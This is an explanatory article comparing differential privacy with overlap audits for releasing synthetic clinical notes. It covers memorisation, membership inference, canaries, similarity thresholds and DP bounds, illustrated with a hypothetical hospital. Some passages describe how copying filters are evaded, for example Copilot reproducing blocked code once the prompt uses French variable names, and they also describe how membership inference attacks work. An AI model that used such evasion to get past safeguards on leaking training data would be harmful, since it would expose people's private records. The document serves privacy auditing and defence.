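# Differentially private synthetic text and plagiarism-threshold audits

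## Releasing synthetic text in place of private records

Synthetic text is written by a computer program to stand in for documents that people wrote. An organisation that holds private documents, such as medical notes or customer messages, may publish synthetic ones so that outsiders can study them, or train software on them, without seeing the originals. It then has to show that the synthetic documents do not reveal the private ones. It can do an overlap audit, or plagiarism-threshold audit, in which it compares the two sets and approves the release if the overlap stays under a chosen threshold. Or it can produce the text by a procedure with differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much any one private document can affect the output.

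A hospital with 100,000 discharge notes, one per patient, might want to publish 50,000 synthetic notes. A doctor writes a discharge note when a patient leaves, recording the reason for admission, the treatment, the medicines and the follow-up plan. Researchers could use the synthetic notes to build software that assigns diagnosis codes or identifies patients who may soon be readmitted. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) observe in *SYNBENCH* that privacy, confidentiality and regulation keep health records, legal documents and financial transactions out of most researchers' reach. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-Note*, a large collection of real notes, holds 331,794 de-identified discharge summaries from 145,915 patients of a Boston hospital, but only credentialed users can access them. Under the guidelines for the parent database, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2021) describe in *MIMIC-IV*,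 users should also treat any derived dataset or model as sensitive and share it under the same agreement as the source.

Publishing real notes with the names removed has a poor record of protecting privacy, though it would be simpler than releasing synthetic text. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) describe the standard example in *Differential Privacy*. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released health data on state employees without names or addresses. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 to look for the state governor, William Weld. Six people in the city had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal district. The health data also listed birth date, sex and postal district, so Sweeney could identify Weld's medical records.

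Social services face the same difficulty, and a recent release there resembles the hospital's plan. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) started with 63,142 private case notes on 1,682 clients of a US agency that helps people with housing, and published 3,137 synthetic notes about 87 invented clients. They used a model on their own machines to extract facts from the real notes, sampled invented case histories from statistics on those facts, and had an outside model turn the histories into prose, with 146 redacted real notes as examples of style. They checked the output for copying but did not claim differential privacy.

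Synthetic text offers some protection because outsiders never get access to the generator. After releasing synthetic notes, a hospital can keep the model private or delete it, so nobody outside can probe it with adversarial prompts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an advantage of releasing data instead of a model, along with users' ability to read, filter and label the data. The paper also describes the belief that synthetic data is inherently private as a common and dangerous misconception. How synthetic text can expose private records depends on how it is generated.

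### How a language model writes, and what it retains

A language model is a program that estimates which token is likely to come next in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "Mary had a little". A model gives "lamb" a high probability here and "the" a low one, even though "the" is a common word, because the line needs a noun. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

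An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. With words as tokens, "discharged home on warfarin" contains two 3-grams, "discharged home on" and "home on warfarin". Shared n-grams are the usual sign of copying. The simplest kind of language model also uses n-grams, estimating the next token from how often each one occurs in a body of text.

Developers pretrain a large model on an enormous quantity of general text, adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, specialised collection. The hospital could fine-tune a public model on the 100,000 notes, then prompt it for new ones, with conditions such as pneumonia and hip fracture in the same proportions as in the real notes. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) studies this method.

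Each step of fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact words in some real notes. Most of the effect is useful, because the model learns the order of the sections and which drugs go with which conditions. But the same calculation also raises the probability of one patient's telephone number, and it doesn't distinguish personal details from useful patterns. Training often passes over the collection several times, so each note affects the weights more than once. Carlini and colleagues call it unintended memorisation when a model may reveal training text that is irrelevant to its task. Repeated text makes this worse, and medical records contain a lot of it. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) points to the habit of copying text from one note to the next, which can expose a model to the same patient's details many times.

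Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, count facts and writing styles, as well as strings of words, among the things a model can retain. A model can express these facts and styles in wording that appears nowhere in its training data. A generator can also leak without fine-tuning. If the hospital leaves the public model unchanged and puts a few real notes into each prompt as examples, the model can copy from the prompt.

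### How a release can expose a patient

Suppose a hospital removes the patient's name from a real note that includes the line "Fell from organ loft while tuning pipes; declines transfusion on religious grounds." Anyone who knows the man would still recognise him.

The most obvious failure is word-for-word copying, where a line from a private record appears in a synthetic note. But the length of the overlap alone does not measure the harm. "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" is a stock phrase that appears in many notes and identifies nobody, so Ronaghi and colleagues separate templated wording from text specific to one patient.

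A release can also paraphrase a recognisable record. A synthetic note might read "Church organ tuner admitted after a fall at work; refused blood products." It shares only the word "organ" with the original record, but an acquaintance would learn as much from either. A search for names and other identifiers would flag neither. This search is the simplest privacy check in the literature on synthetic medical text, and the review *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025) warns that it does not stop attacks that re-identify people through implicit features.

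The least visible failure is that someone can infer a person was in the data. No synthetic note mentions the patient who was an organ tuner, but his record shifted the model slightly and made some of its phrasing a little more common in the output. Someone who already has a copy of his note can detect the shift. Whether this matters depends on the dataset. Being in a general hospital's notes reveals only that he was admitted, but if all the notes came from an HIV clinic or a psychiatric ward, it would come close to revealing his diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced attacks of this kind, used a hospital discharge dataset as one of its test cases because membership in it is itself sensitive.

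A release does not fail when it allows an unwelcome inference about someone that could have been drawn without their data. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker, Rick, who joins a study in the early 1950s that finds that smoking causes lung cancer. Rick's insurer may now charge him more, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so the harm comes from a fact about smokers in general, not from his data. Likewise, if the synthetic notes show that patients on a certain drug often develop kidney trouble, a reader may correctly guess that a neighbour who takes it has kidney trouble, whether or not the neighbour was ever in the hospital.

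### Measuring the output or constraining the procedure

Once the release is finished, the hospital can run an overlap audit, which compares each of the 50,000 synthetic notes with each of the 100,000 real ones, five billion pairs in all, and flags every synthetic note whose similarity to a real one passes a threshold. The hospital chooses the similarity measure and the threshold, and a clean result holds for those choices and that set of notes. If the hospital runs the generator again, it must audit the new notes. Lin and colleagues relied on this type of check, looking for long runs of tokens that the synthetic notes shared with the real notes used as style examples.

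Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that generates the notes. Nobody can confirm it by reading the release, since the same 50,000 notes could have come from a procedure without that property. The evidence is a proof about the algorithm, along with grounds for believing that the software implements it correctly. Vendors can overstate the privacy their products provide, and in March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines to help organisations evaluate such claims. The technique is fairly mature, and its users include large technology companies and the US Census Bureau. Discharge notes are a harder case than census tables because they are long, vary in structure and contain a lot of free text, difficulties that *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) highlights.

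### The differential privacy inequality

A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the whole randomised procedure, from reading the private notes to printing the release. D could be the hospital's 100,000 notes and D′ the same notes without the organ tuner's. Pr is the probability over the random choices inside M, with the data held fixed. S is any set of outcomes, such as "all releases that mention an organ loft", and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε), which is zero or more, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 the data can have no influence, and as ε grows the limit loosens until it has no practical effect. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for outcomes that exceed the ratio limit. Practitioners set it below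 one divided by the number of records. A rule of thumb that Ponomareva and colleagues cite, one over the number of records to the power 1.1, gives the hospital a δ of about three in a million. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so it limits how much a record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome.

For example, suppose 412 of the notes record sepsis, and the hospital wants to publish that count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the hospital adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away evenly on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. The published figure will be within 6 of the true count about 95 percent of the time. Let S be the outcome that the published figure is 412 or more. The probability of S is 0.50 with all 412 patients included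 and 0.303 with one of them removed. The ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.65, the maximum that ε = 0.5 allows. A reader who knew everything about the other patients, and thought this one was equally likely to be in or out of the count, could be at most 62 percent confident either way after seeing the figure.

The same noise would swamp a count of 3. Rare things suffer most under differential privacy, in text as in tables.

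The same differential privacy inequality applies to a release of synthetic notes, except that the outcome is now 50,000 documents and the randomness must be added during training or generation. The limit holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the algorithm and every record except the target's, and it covers attacks not yet invented.

Post-processing is anything done to a differentially private output without using the private data again, and it cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. For example, a hospital can round a differentially private sepsis figure. If it fine-tuned a model with differential privacy, it can also generate as many synthetic notes from that model as it likes, and a university can train ten classifiers on them. Deleting the synthetic notes that look too much like real ones is not post-processing, because it requires comparing them with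 the private notes.

The privacy budgets of separate uses of the same records add up, a rule called composition. If the hospital publishes the sepsis count at ε = 0.5 and later releases synthetic notes made from the same records at ε = 3, the two releases together have ε = 3.5, and any δ's add in the same way. For procedures that use the data thousands of times, such as training, specialised accounting methods give a smaller total than plain addition.

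The privacy unit is the one record by which D and D′ differ. Each patient in this hospital has one note, so the note and the patient are the same unit. If a patient had three notes, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note would give that patient only a weaker guarantee of ε = 3, so the choice of unit needs as much care as the choice of budget.

### Membership inference and canaries

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the private dataset. The attacker may be able to query the model or may have only the published text, like anyone who downloads the hospital's release.

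A membership inference attack scores each candidate record and flags those above a cut-off. Its true-positive rate is the share of real members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the trade-off between the two rates over every cut-off, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. Because the AUC averages over all cut-offs, it can be near 0.5 even when the attack identifies a handful of people with near certainty. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore argues for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent.

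A canary is an artificial text that a tester plants in the private data and later looks for traces of. Carlini and colleagues named it after the bird in the coal mine and used sentences such as "The random number is 281265017". The digits are random, so a model that assigns them a much higher probability than other digits must have retained them from training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants secret codes in fine-tuning data in much the same way. The hospital could add a few invented notes with made-up locker numbers to the real ones and search the release for them. Finding one would prove a leak, but a leak would still be possible if the search found none. Meeus and colleagues therefore describe an audit as setting a lower bound on the risk, whereas a provable guarantee sets an upper bound.

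## Auditing a release for copied text

To run an overlap audit, the hospital would put the private and synthetic notes into a common form, index the private ones, measure how similar each synthetic note is to them, and flag every score above a threshold. It would then run the same comparison on notes that cannot contain copies, to measure how much overlap arises by chance, and have someone read the flagged passages. Two auditors who make different choices at any of these steps can reach opposite verdicts on the same 50,000 notes.

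### Preparing and indexing the notes

Normalisation removes trivial differences, usually by converting text to lower case, dropping punctuation and collapsing runs of spaces. Without it, a small change can hide a copy. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an option to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. With this option on, Copilot still produced public code almost word for word, with different capitals or spacing.

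Editing after generation can hide copies in the same way. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 1,281 anonymised clinical texts in Portuguese and released 54,518 synthetic notes. While preparing a larger draft set, they replaced Brazilian expressions with European ones in 71,381 notes and restored missing accents in 60,590. An exact comparison of the final notes with the originals would miss any copied sentence that these corrections had changed, so an audit should also cover the raw output.

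Redaction can create matches between real and synthetic text. Lin and colleagues had removed names from their real case notes, which could reduce a sentence about any client to "case manager met with in the office to check in". Their synthetic notes matched that string.

The hospital can find exact copies without comparing five billion pairs one at a time. A program can list every 10-gram in the private notes once, then look up each 10-gram of the release in the list. If notes average 300 words, the list has at most 29 million entries and the release needs about 15 million lookups, which an ordinary computer can manage. A Bloom filter can store the list in less space. It never misses a stored entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Ippolito and colleagues fitted the 10-grams of an 800-gigabyte text collection into 1.6 gigabytes this way, partly by leaving out those that occurred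 only once, because models mostly memorise repeated text. The hospital should keep those 10-grams, since the sentence that identifies a patient may well occur only once.

Finding looser matches requires a different search. Lee, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, looked for plagiarism by the language model GPT-2. They used a keyword search engine to fetch the ten training documents most similar to each generated text, then an alignment algorithm to find the closest passages within them. A short list of documents can be enough, since fetching 30 instead of 5 raised the plagiarism rate they measured only from 1.46 to 1.54 percent.

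### Measures of similarity

Suppose the generator adds three words to the organ tuner's line, "Fell from organ loft while tuning pipes; declines transfusion on religious grounds." The synthetic note reads "Fell from the organ loft while tuning the pipes; declines any transfusion on religious grounds."

If the hospital flags any shared run of ten or more words, this pair passes. After normalisation the longest shared run is four words, "organ loft while tuning", because each inserted word breaks the sequence. The hospital might instead use edit distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Here the distance is 3. Dividing it by the 15 words of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.80, so a threshold of 0.75 would flag the pair.

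The table gives this pair's scores on five common measures. The last column gives the scores for the paraphrase "Church organ tuner admitted after a fall at work; refused blood products."

| Measure | Calculation | Three words inserted | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | Longest sequence of consecutive words found in both texts | 4 words | 1 word |
| 3-gram Jaccard | Distinct 3-grams in both texts, divided by distinct 3-grams in either | 0.21 | 0 |
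| 3-gram coverage | Share of the synthetic text's words that lie inside a shared 3-gram | 53% | 0 |
| BLEU | Average match rate for sequences of one to four words, with a penalty for short texts | 0.39 | 0 |
| Edit similarity | 1 minus edit distance divided by the longer length | 0.80 | 0 |

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a translation against a human one. It uses a geometric mean of match rates, so one low rate pulls down the whole score. In the example, 12 of the 15 single words match, but only 2 of the 12 four-word sequences do.

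Edit distance did best on this pair because both texts were a single line, but it does badly on whole notes. If a 300-word synthetic note copies the 12-word line exactly and shares nothing else with the original, its edit similarity is about 0.04. An auditor who uses edit distance therefore has to compare notes passage by passage. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides the length of the longest shared run by the length of the shorter text, which creates the same problem when both texts are long.

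None of the five measures catches the paraphrase, but comparing embeddings might. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Auditors usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also describes asking a language model whether one text reformulates another.

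How an auditor combines the distances matters as much as the embedding. Lopes and Félix assessed the privacy of their Portuguese notes using cosine similarity and the Hausdorff distance between embeddings, on 1,000 of the synthetic notes. They list no search for shared wording among their methods. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any text to its nearest neighbour in the other set. A single odd note can make it large even if the other 999 are exact copies, so a high value is not evidence that the notes are original.

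### Choosing a threshold with a control corpus

No similarity score marks the point at which copying begins, so it helps to know how familiar kinds of text score. *Agent-R²* (2026) gives some reference points from an audit of whether the training tasks for an AI agent overlapped with the benchmarks used to test it. Two different issues of the same US Treasury bulletin have a 5-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.36, although neither is a copy of the other. The training documents averaged 0.005 against one benchmark, with a maximum of 0.125. On cosine similarity, a paraphrase scored 0.93, while benchmark prompts averaged 0.46 against their nearest neighbours in the same benchmark.

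Discharge notes from one hospital probably resemble each other at least as much as two issues of a bulletin do. To measure this, the hospital needs a control corpus, a set of texts of the same kind that cannot have been copied from the private records. It could use 50,000 discharge notes from the following year. If 400 of them share a ten-word run with the private notes, common templates and habits of phrasing account for that much overlap. If 2,000 of 50,000 synthetic notes share such a run, templates and phrasing don't explain the other 1,600.

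*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbot answers with a control corpus of human writing. The chatbots were given ordinary writing tasks, and the study measured how much of each answer lay inside a string of at least 50 characters that also appeared in a ten-terabyte collection of web text. The average was between 7 and 15 percent, depending on the model. The control corpus contained human answers to similar tasks, posted online after the models' training data ended and absent from the web collection. The median human answer had no matching string of that length.

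Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7 percent. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews that overlapped by 80 percent or more and found that 101 were copied from older reviews on the same site and 21 from other sites, so the control corpus itself contained plagiarism. The hospital could have the same problem if doctors paste text from last year's notes, so it should leave returning patients out of the controls.

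For tables of data, a standard method turns the comparison into a single score. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes it as distance to closest record. The auditor finds the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest real one, does the same for a held-out set of real records, and takes a low percentile α of the held-out distances as the cut-off:

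score = (number of synthetic records closer than the cut-off) ÷ (α/100 × number of held-out records)

With 50,000 held-out notes and α = 2, 1,000 of the held-out notes are closer than the cut-off. If 3,000 of the hospital's 50,000 synthetic notes are also closer than the cut-off, the score is 3. A score of 1 means that synthetic records are suspiciously close no more often than genuine ones.

Comparing totals can still hide five copied notes if the synthetic notes overlap less than the controls on average. To look for them, the hospital can discard every matching 10-gram that also occurs in the control corpus and read the remaining matches.

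### Two audits from 2026

Lin and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance. They flagged a synthetic note if it shared a run of ten or more tokens with one of the style examples in its prompt, or if the two had a 10-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.10 or more. None of the 18,822 note-example pairs reached either threshold. The longest shared run was eight tokens, and half of the notes shared no run longer than two tokens.

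Lin and colleagues also compared the release with the whole private collection. Of the 210,039 distinct 10-grams in the synthetic notes, 13 also appeared in the real notes. They read all 13 and classed them as boilerplate about voicemails, meetings and bus passes. They present the results as evidence against memorisation and paraphrased copying and "not as a formal privacy guarantee". The evidence against word-for-word copying is good, but matching 10-grams is weak evidence about paraphrase, since the organ tuner's paraphrase shares no two consecutive words with the original.

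Calling a phrase "boilerplate" is a matter of judgement. Twelve of the 13 phrases occur in only one real note each, including "a bus pass to get back to his camp case", which hints at where one client was living. If Lin and colleagues had applied their ten-token rule to the whole collection, it would have flagged the synthetic notes that contain these phrases. Their judgement is still plausible because no synthetic note shared more than eight tokens with the examples in its prompt, so the ten-word matches were with real notes outside the prompt.

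As a control, Lin and colleagues had the same model write 162 notes from one-line scenarios, with no real notes in the prompt. None of the 10,419 distinct 10-grams in these notes matched the private collection. But at the rate found in the main release, a set of that size would contain about 0.6 matches on average, so the control is too small to show whether access to real notes made a difference.

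Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, had a different concern, that commercial models had memorised published fiction during pretraining. They derived a writing prompt from each of about 10,000 human short stories, had five models each write a story from it, and compared the results with the original. They counted an exact overlap if the two stories shared a 13-gram, and a near-verbatim overlap if the stories had at least 5 percent coverage by shared 8-grams, at least four distinct shared 8-grams, and a shared run of at least 30 tokens. In both cases the overlap had to exceed what they found in control comparisons with shuffled human stories.

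The rules flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons, or 0.7 percent. All 352 met the 13-gram rule, and 73 also met the near-verbatim rule. The rate ranged from 0.43 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest cases were often-reprinted works such as *The Yellow Wallpaper* and *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow*. Russell and colleagues treat the screen as a check on their other results, not as proof that a model had seen a particular story.

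These thresholds suit stories of about 5,000 words, where two authors working from the same plot may share a few phrases by accident. They would be far too loose for the hospital's notes. The line about the organ tuner is 12 words long, so a synthetic note could reproduce all of it without sharing a 13-gram with the original. The ten-token rule of Lin and colleagues would flag the copied line.

### Where the thresholds came from

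Most thresholds come from other fields, earlier papers or a researcher's reading of examples. Russell and colleagues took the 13-gram rule from the 2020 paper on GPT-3. Aerni and colleagues chose 50 characters as a midpoint between stock phrases and rare text. Earlier studies that deliberately tried to extract training data used 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) flags documents that score above 45 on ChrF++, which measures overlap in words and characters. In machine translation, a score of 45 roughly corresponds to poor but intelligible output.

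In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues set an influential threshold for counting near-copies as well as exact ones. They labelled a model's continuation of a training text as memorised if its BLEU score against the true continuation was above 0.75. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and warned that it could overcount or undercount memorisation, since a human reader might not see copying in every case. They found up to twice as much memorisation with this definition as with exact matching.

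A fixed threshold has a further weakness, which researchers on tabular data tried to remove. A synthetic record close to a very common kind of real record is no cause for concern, while the same distance from an unusual record may be. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2024), in *Data Plagiarism Index*, proposed a score that adjusts for this. For each private record, the auditor pools the synthetic records with a reference set of real records that the generator never saw, finds the nearest neighbours in the pool, and divides the number of synthetic neighbours by the number of reference ones:

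ρ(x) = synthetic neighbours of x ÷ reference neighbours of x

With ten neighbours, five synthetic and five reference notes give an index of 1, which Ward and colleagues read as no copying. Eight synthetic and two reference notes give 4, a sign of serious copying, and two synthetic and eight reference notes give 0.25, a sign that the generator has barely learned this region of the data. A note about a routine hip replacement has many near neighbours of both kinds, so its index stays near 1 however close they are. If many synthetic notes but few reference notes are close to the organ tuner's note, its index rises.

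Ward and colleagues tested the index on a generator trained on a standard census income dataset. The highest scores clustered in a small outlying group of married, white, middle-aged people with large capital gains. The generator had copied most from unusual records, which are also the ones most likely to identify someone when copied. They also used the index for a membership inference attack, as others have done with overlap scores.

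### Paraphrases that pass and boilerplate that fails

Copied text can pass an audit that looks for exact wording, even if the audit works perfectly. Ippolito and colleagues showed this with a filter that stopped models from choosing any token that would complete a 10-gram on a stored list from the training data. The models still produced close copies with spelling errors, altered punctuation or "&" in place of "and". Similarly, Copilot stopped short when the researchers prompted it with the original wording of a famous routine from the video game *Quake*, but when they gave it French variable names, it wrote out the whole routine with French names.

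If the hospital regenerated every flagged note until it passed, it would be using a filter of this kind. Each new attempt comes from the same generator, and the notes that pass may include copies that differ from the original just enough to avoid being flagged. Even if the notes were differentially private, this filtering would not count as post-processing.

Suppressing exact copies can increase the number of loose ones. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests a method that reduces recitation by altering a model's internal activity during generation. At weak settings, a larger share of outputs had no exact match with the training text but a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The paper cautions that high cosine similarity can also reflect a shared subject rather than a leak. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (Borec, Sadler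 and Schlangen, 2024) found that fine-tuned models could echo their training text without matching it completely, and calls this soft memorisation.

Tools designed to find paraphrase do better but still miss many cases. On a standard set of plagiarism cases, Lee and colleagues' tool found 99 percent of verbatim copies, 72 percent of paraphrases and 41 percent of cases that reused an idea in condensed or expanded form. On a second set, built for machine-written text, the figures were 87, 79 and 30 percent. The tool rarely raised a false alarm on either set, partly because Lee and colleagues had made it stricter after they checked 200 early results by hand and found that about half of the supposed paraphrases were wrong. They describe their plagiarism rates as a lower bound.

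An audit can also make the opposite error and flag text that nobody copied. Thousands of the hospital's notes might end with the 15-word sentence "Return to the emergency department if you develop fever, chest pain or shortness of breath." A ten-word rule would flag every synthetic note that contains it, and the organ tuner's line would be hard to find among the false alarms. Aerni and colleagues saw the same mixture among their 50-character matches. Some, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", appeared on only a handful of web pages, and others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

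Medical records make the error more likely because much of their content is predictable. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can correctly reconstruct a patient's sequence of diagnoses and treatments from clinical patterns, without having retained anything about that patient. A synthetic note that gives a stroke patient the usual scan, drug and referral will match many real notes.

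Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ippolito and colleagues note that a short n-gram flags common phrases, while a long one misses memorised text. Control corpora help identify boilerplate, because stock phrases usually appear in them too. Counting how many private notes contain a phrase helps less than one might expect, because most of the boilerplate phrases that Lin and colleagues found appeared in only one note each. Someone who knows enough about the patients or the work to recognise identifying details still has to read the hits.

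### Scanning everything and scanning a sample

If the hospital checks all 50,000 synthetic notes against all 100,000 private ones, it can establish with no margin of error whether they share a ten-word run, given the normalisation used. If they share none, no future attack can change that result. This rules out the most blatant kind of leak, long passages copied from a patient's note, so a hospital that skips the check takes a needless risk.

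Organisations often treat low similarity to the original data as evidence of privacy. According to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), half of the leading vendors of synthetic data rely entirely on similarity measures to demonstrate privacy to their clients, and the European Commission used them to assess synthetic records of cancer patients. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 privacy experts about tabular data. After three rounds of anonymous scoring, the experts agreed that no one should report privacy using similarity measures alone. Ward and colleagues point out that many of these checks are hypothesis tests that assume the data are private, and that failing to reject this assumption does not confirm it.

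The scores can leak information because the auditor computes them from the private records. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* criticises vendors for showing clients the exact scores of every synthetic dataset they generate. A hospital that publishes its audit should report only the overall result, not which notes came close to which records.

Sampling from the generator gives a weaker result than scanning the finished release. If the hospital generates 10,000 test notes and finds no copies, the generator may still copy text in a larger release. For a generator that copies at a rate p, the chance of finding no copies in 10,000 independent notes is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a release of 50,000 notes would contain about 15 copies,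 and a million notes about 300. For other sample sizes, the limit when no copies are found is about 3 divided by the number of notes tested.

Copying can be rare enough for an audit of a sample to miss it. Aerni and colleagues found matches of at least 100 characters in about 2.5 percent of the chatbots' answers and matches of at least 1,000 characters in about 0.01 percent. At the lower rate, a random sample of 10,000 answers would contain none of the longer matches 37 percent of the time. Smaller samples are more likely to miss copies. If Lopes and Félix had searched a random 1,000 of their 54,518 notes for copies and found none, about 160 copied notes could still have been in the release.

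The calculation also holds only for the prompts and settings used in the test. If the hospital tests with prompts for pneumonia and hip fracture, it learns nothing about prompts for a disease that only one patient had, for which the generator has a single real note to draw on.

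## What a differential privacy guarantee says about copying

An overlap audit looks for copies in notes that already exist. With differential privacy, the hospital can limit the chance of a copy before it generates any notes. It chooses the kind of copying it is worried about as the outcome S in the differential privacy inequality.

Suppose the organ tuner's note includes a 50-token passage about how he fell and why he refuses blood. Let S be the set of all releases that contain this passage word for word, and let q be the chance of such a release if his note had not been in the data. q is tiny but not zero, because a language model can produce any string by luck. If his note is in the data,

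Pr[the release contains the passage] ≤ e^ε · q + δ

### The chance of a copied passage

The release is about 15 million words long, so the passage could begin in about 15 million places. Suppose a generator that had never seen the note gave each word of the passage a probability of 0.47, which would be remarkably good guessing. It would then write all 50 words from any one starting place with a probability of about 4 × 10^-17. Over all 15 million places, q is less than one in a billion.

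Shorter passages are more likely to appear by chance. For the tuner's 12-word line, q would be about one in 10,000 if the generator assigned each word a probability of 0.12, which is high for words as odd as "organ loft". The table gives the limit for both passages and for a stock sentence that has a 1 percent chance of appearing anyway. It uses the rule-of-thumb δ for 100,000 records, 3.2 × 10^-6.

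| Passage | Chance without the record (q) | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 3 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, unique to one patient | 1 in a billion | 3.2 in a million | 3.2 in a million | 6.1 in a million |
| 12 words, identifying but guessable | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 30% |
| Stock sentence | 1% | 2.7% | 20% | None |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives the stock sentence a limit of about 30, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. This does little harm, since a stock sentence identifies nobody. For the unique passage, the limit stays at a few in a million even at ε = 8. About half of that limit comes from δ, and at ε = 1 nearly all of it does. A hospital that worries only about long unique passages therefore gains more from a smaller δ than from a smaller ε.

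The limit assumes that the passage occurs in only one record, and it loosens quickly if several patients' notes repeat it.

### Adding up the risk over all patients

A chance of 3.2 in a million is small for one patient, but the hospital has 100,000 of them. Multiplying δ by the number of records gives 0.32.

This total could mean that real notes are published whole. An absurd procedure that independently publishes each patient's whole note with probability δ would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0, the strictest possible value, because adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ. Yet with the hospital's δ, it would have a 27 percent chance of publishing at least one real note. With δ equal to 1/n, or one in 100,000, the chance would be 63 percent.

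The definition allows an algorithm to release a person's whole note with probability δ, so δ has to stay below one divided by the number of records, and preferably far below. Algorithms that add random noise during training do not normally fail in this way. Their δ mostly covers outcomes where the ratio of probabilities slightly exceeds e^ε and no note is released whole. But the same δ can describe either kind of failure, so its value alone cannot distinguish them.

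Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves a version of the copying bound for copyright. Cohen compares a model with one trained in a "clean room", on data from which the developer has removed everything that stems from a given work. The proof needs a dataset in which at most one item stems from any protected work. If the chance of copying a given work in the clean room is at most β, and the data draws on N protected works, the chance of copying any work is at most

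(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

Cohen guesses that a careful user could keep β between one in a million and one in a billion. If the 100,000 notes are the protected works and β is one in a billion, the limit is 0.32 at ε = 1 and 0.61 at ε = 8. Reducing δ to 10^-8 lowers these to 0.0013 and 0.30, and the first term then accounts for nearly all of the limit at ε = 8.

Cohen considers the factor N far too pessimistic, because the sum includes works that have nothing in common with what the model is writing. For example, a synthetic note about childbirth will not reproduce the organ tuner's fall. Even so, Cohen considers the result mostly of theoretical interest, and most practical for datasets of tens of thousands of items, which is a little smaller than the hospital's dataset.

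### The limit on membership inference

The same inequality limits an attacker who wants to know whether the organ tuner's note was in the data. The attacker reads the release and either flags the note or does not. Let S be the set of releases that would lead the attacker to flag it. If the note is absent, the probability of S is the attack's false-positive rate (FPR). If the note is present, it is the true-positive rate (TPR). So

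TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

A second limit comes from the releases that would not lead the attacker to flag the note. Applying the inequality to them with the two datasets swapped gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^-ε · (1 − FPR − δ)

Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the first is smaller up to ε = 2 and the second is smaller at ε = 4. Together they also cap the AUC at e^ε / (1 + e^ε) when δ is negligible.

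| ε | Highest TPR at 5% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 0.17% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 0.74% | 0.88 |
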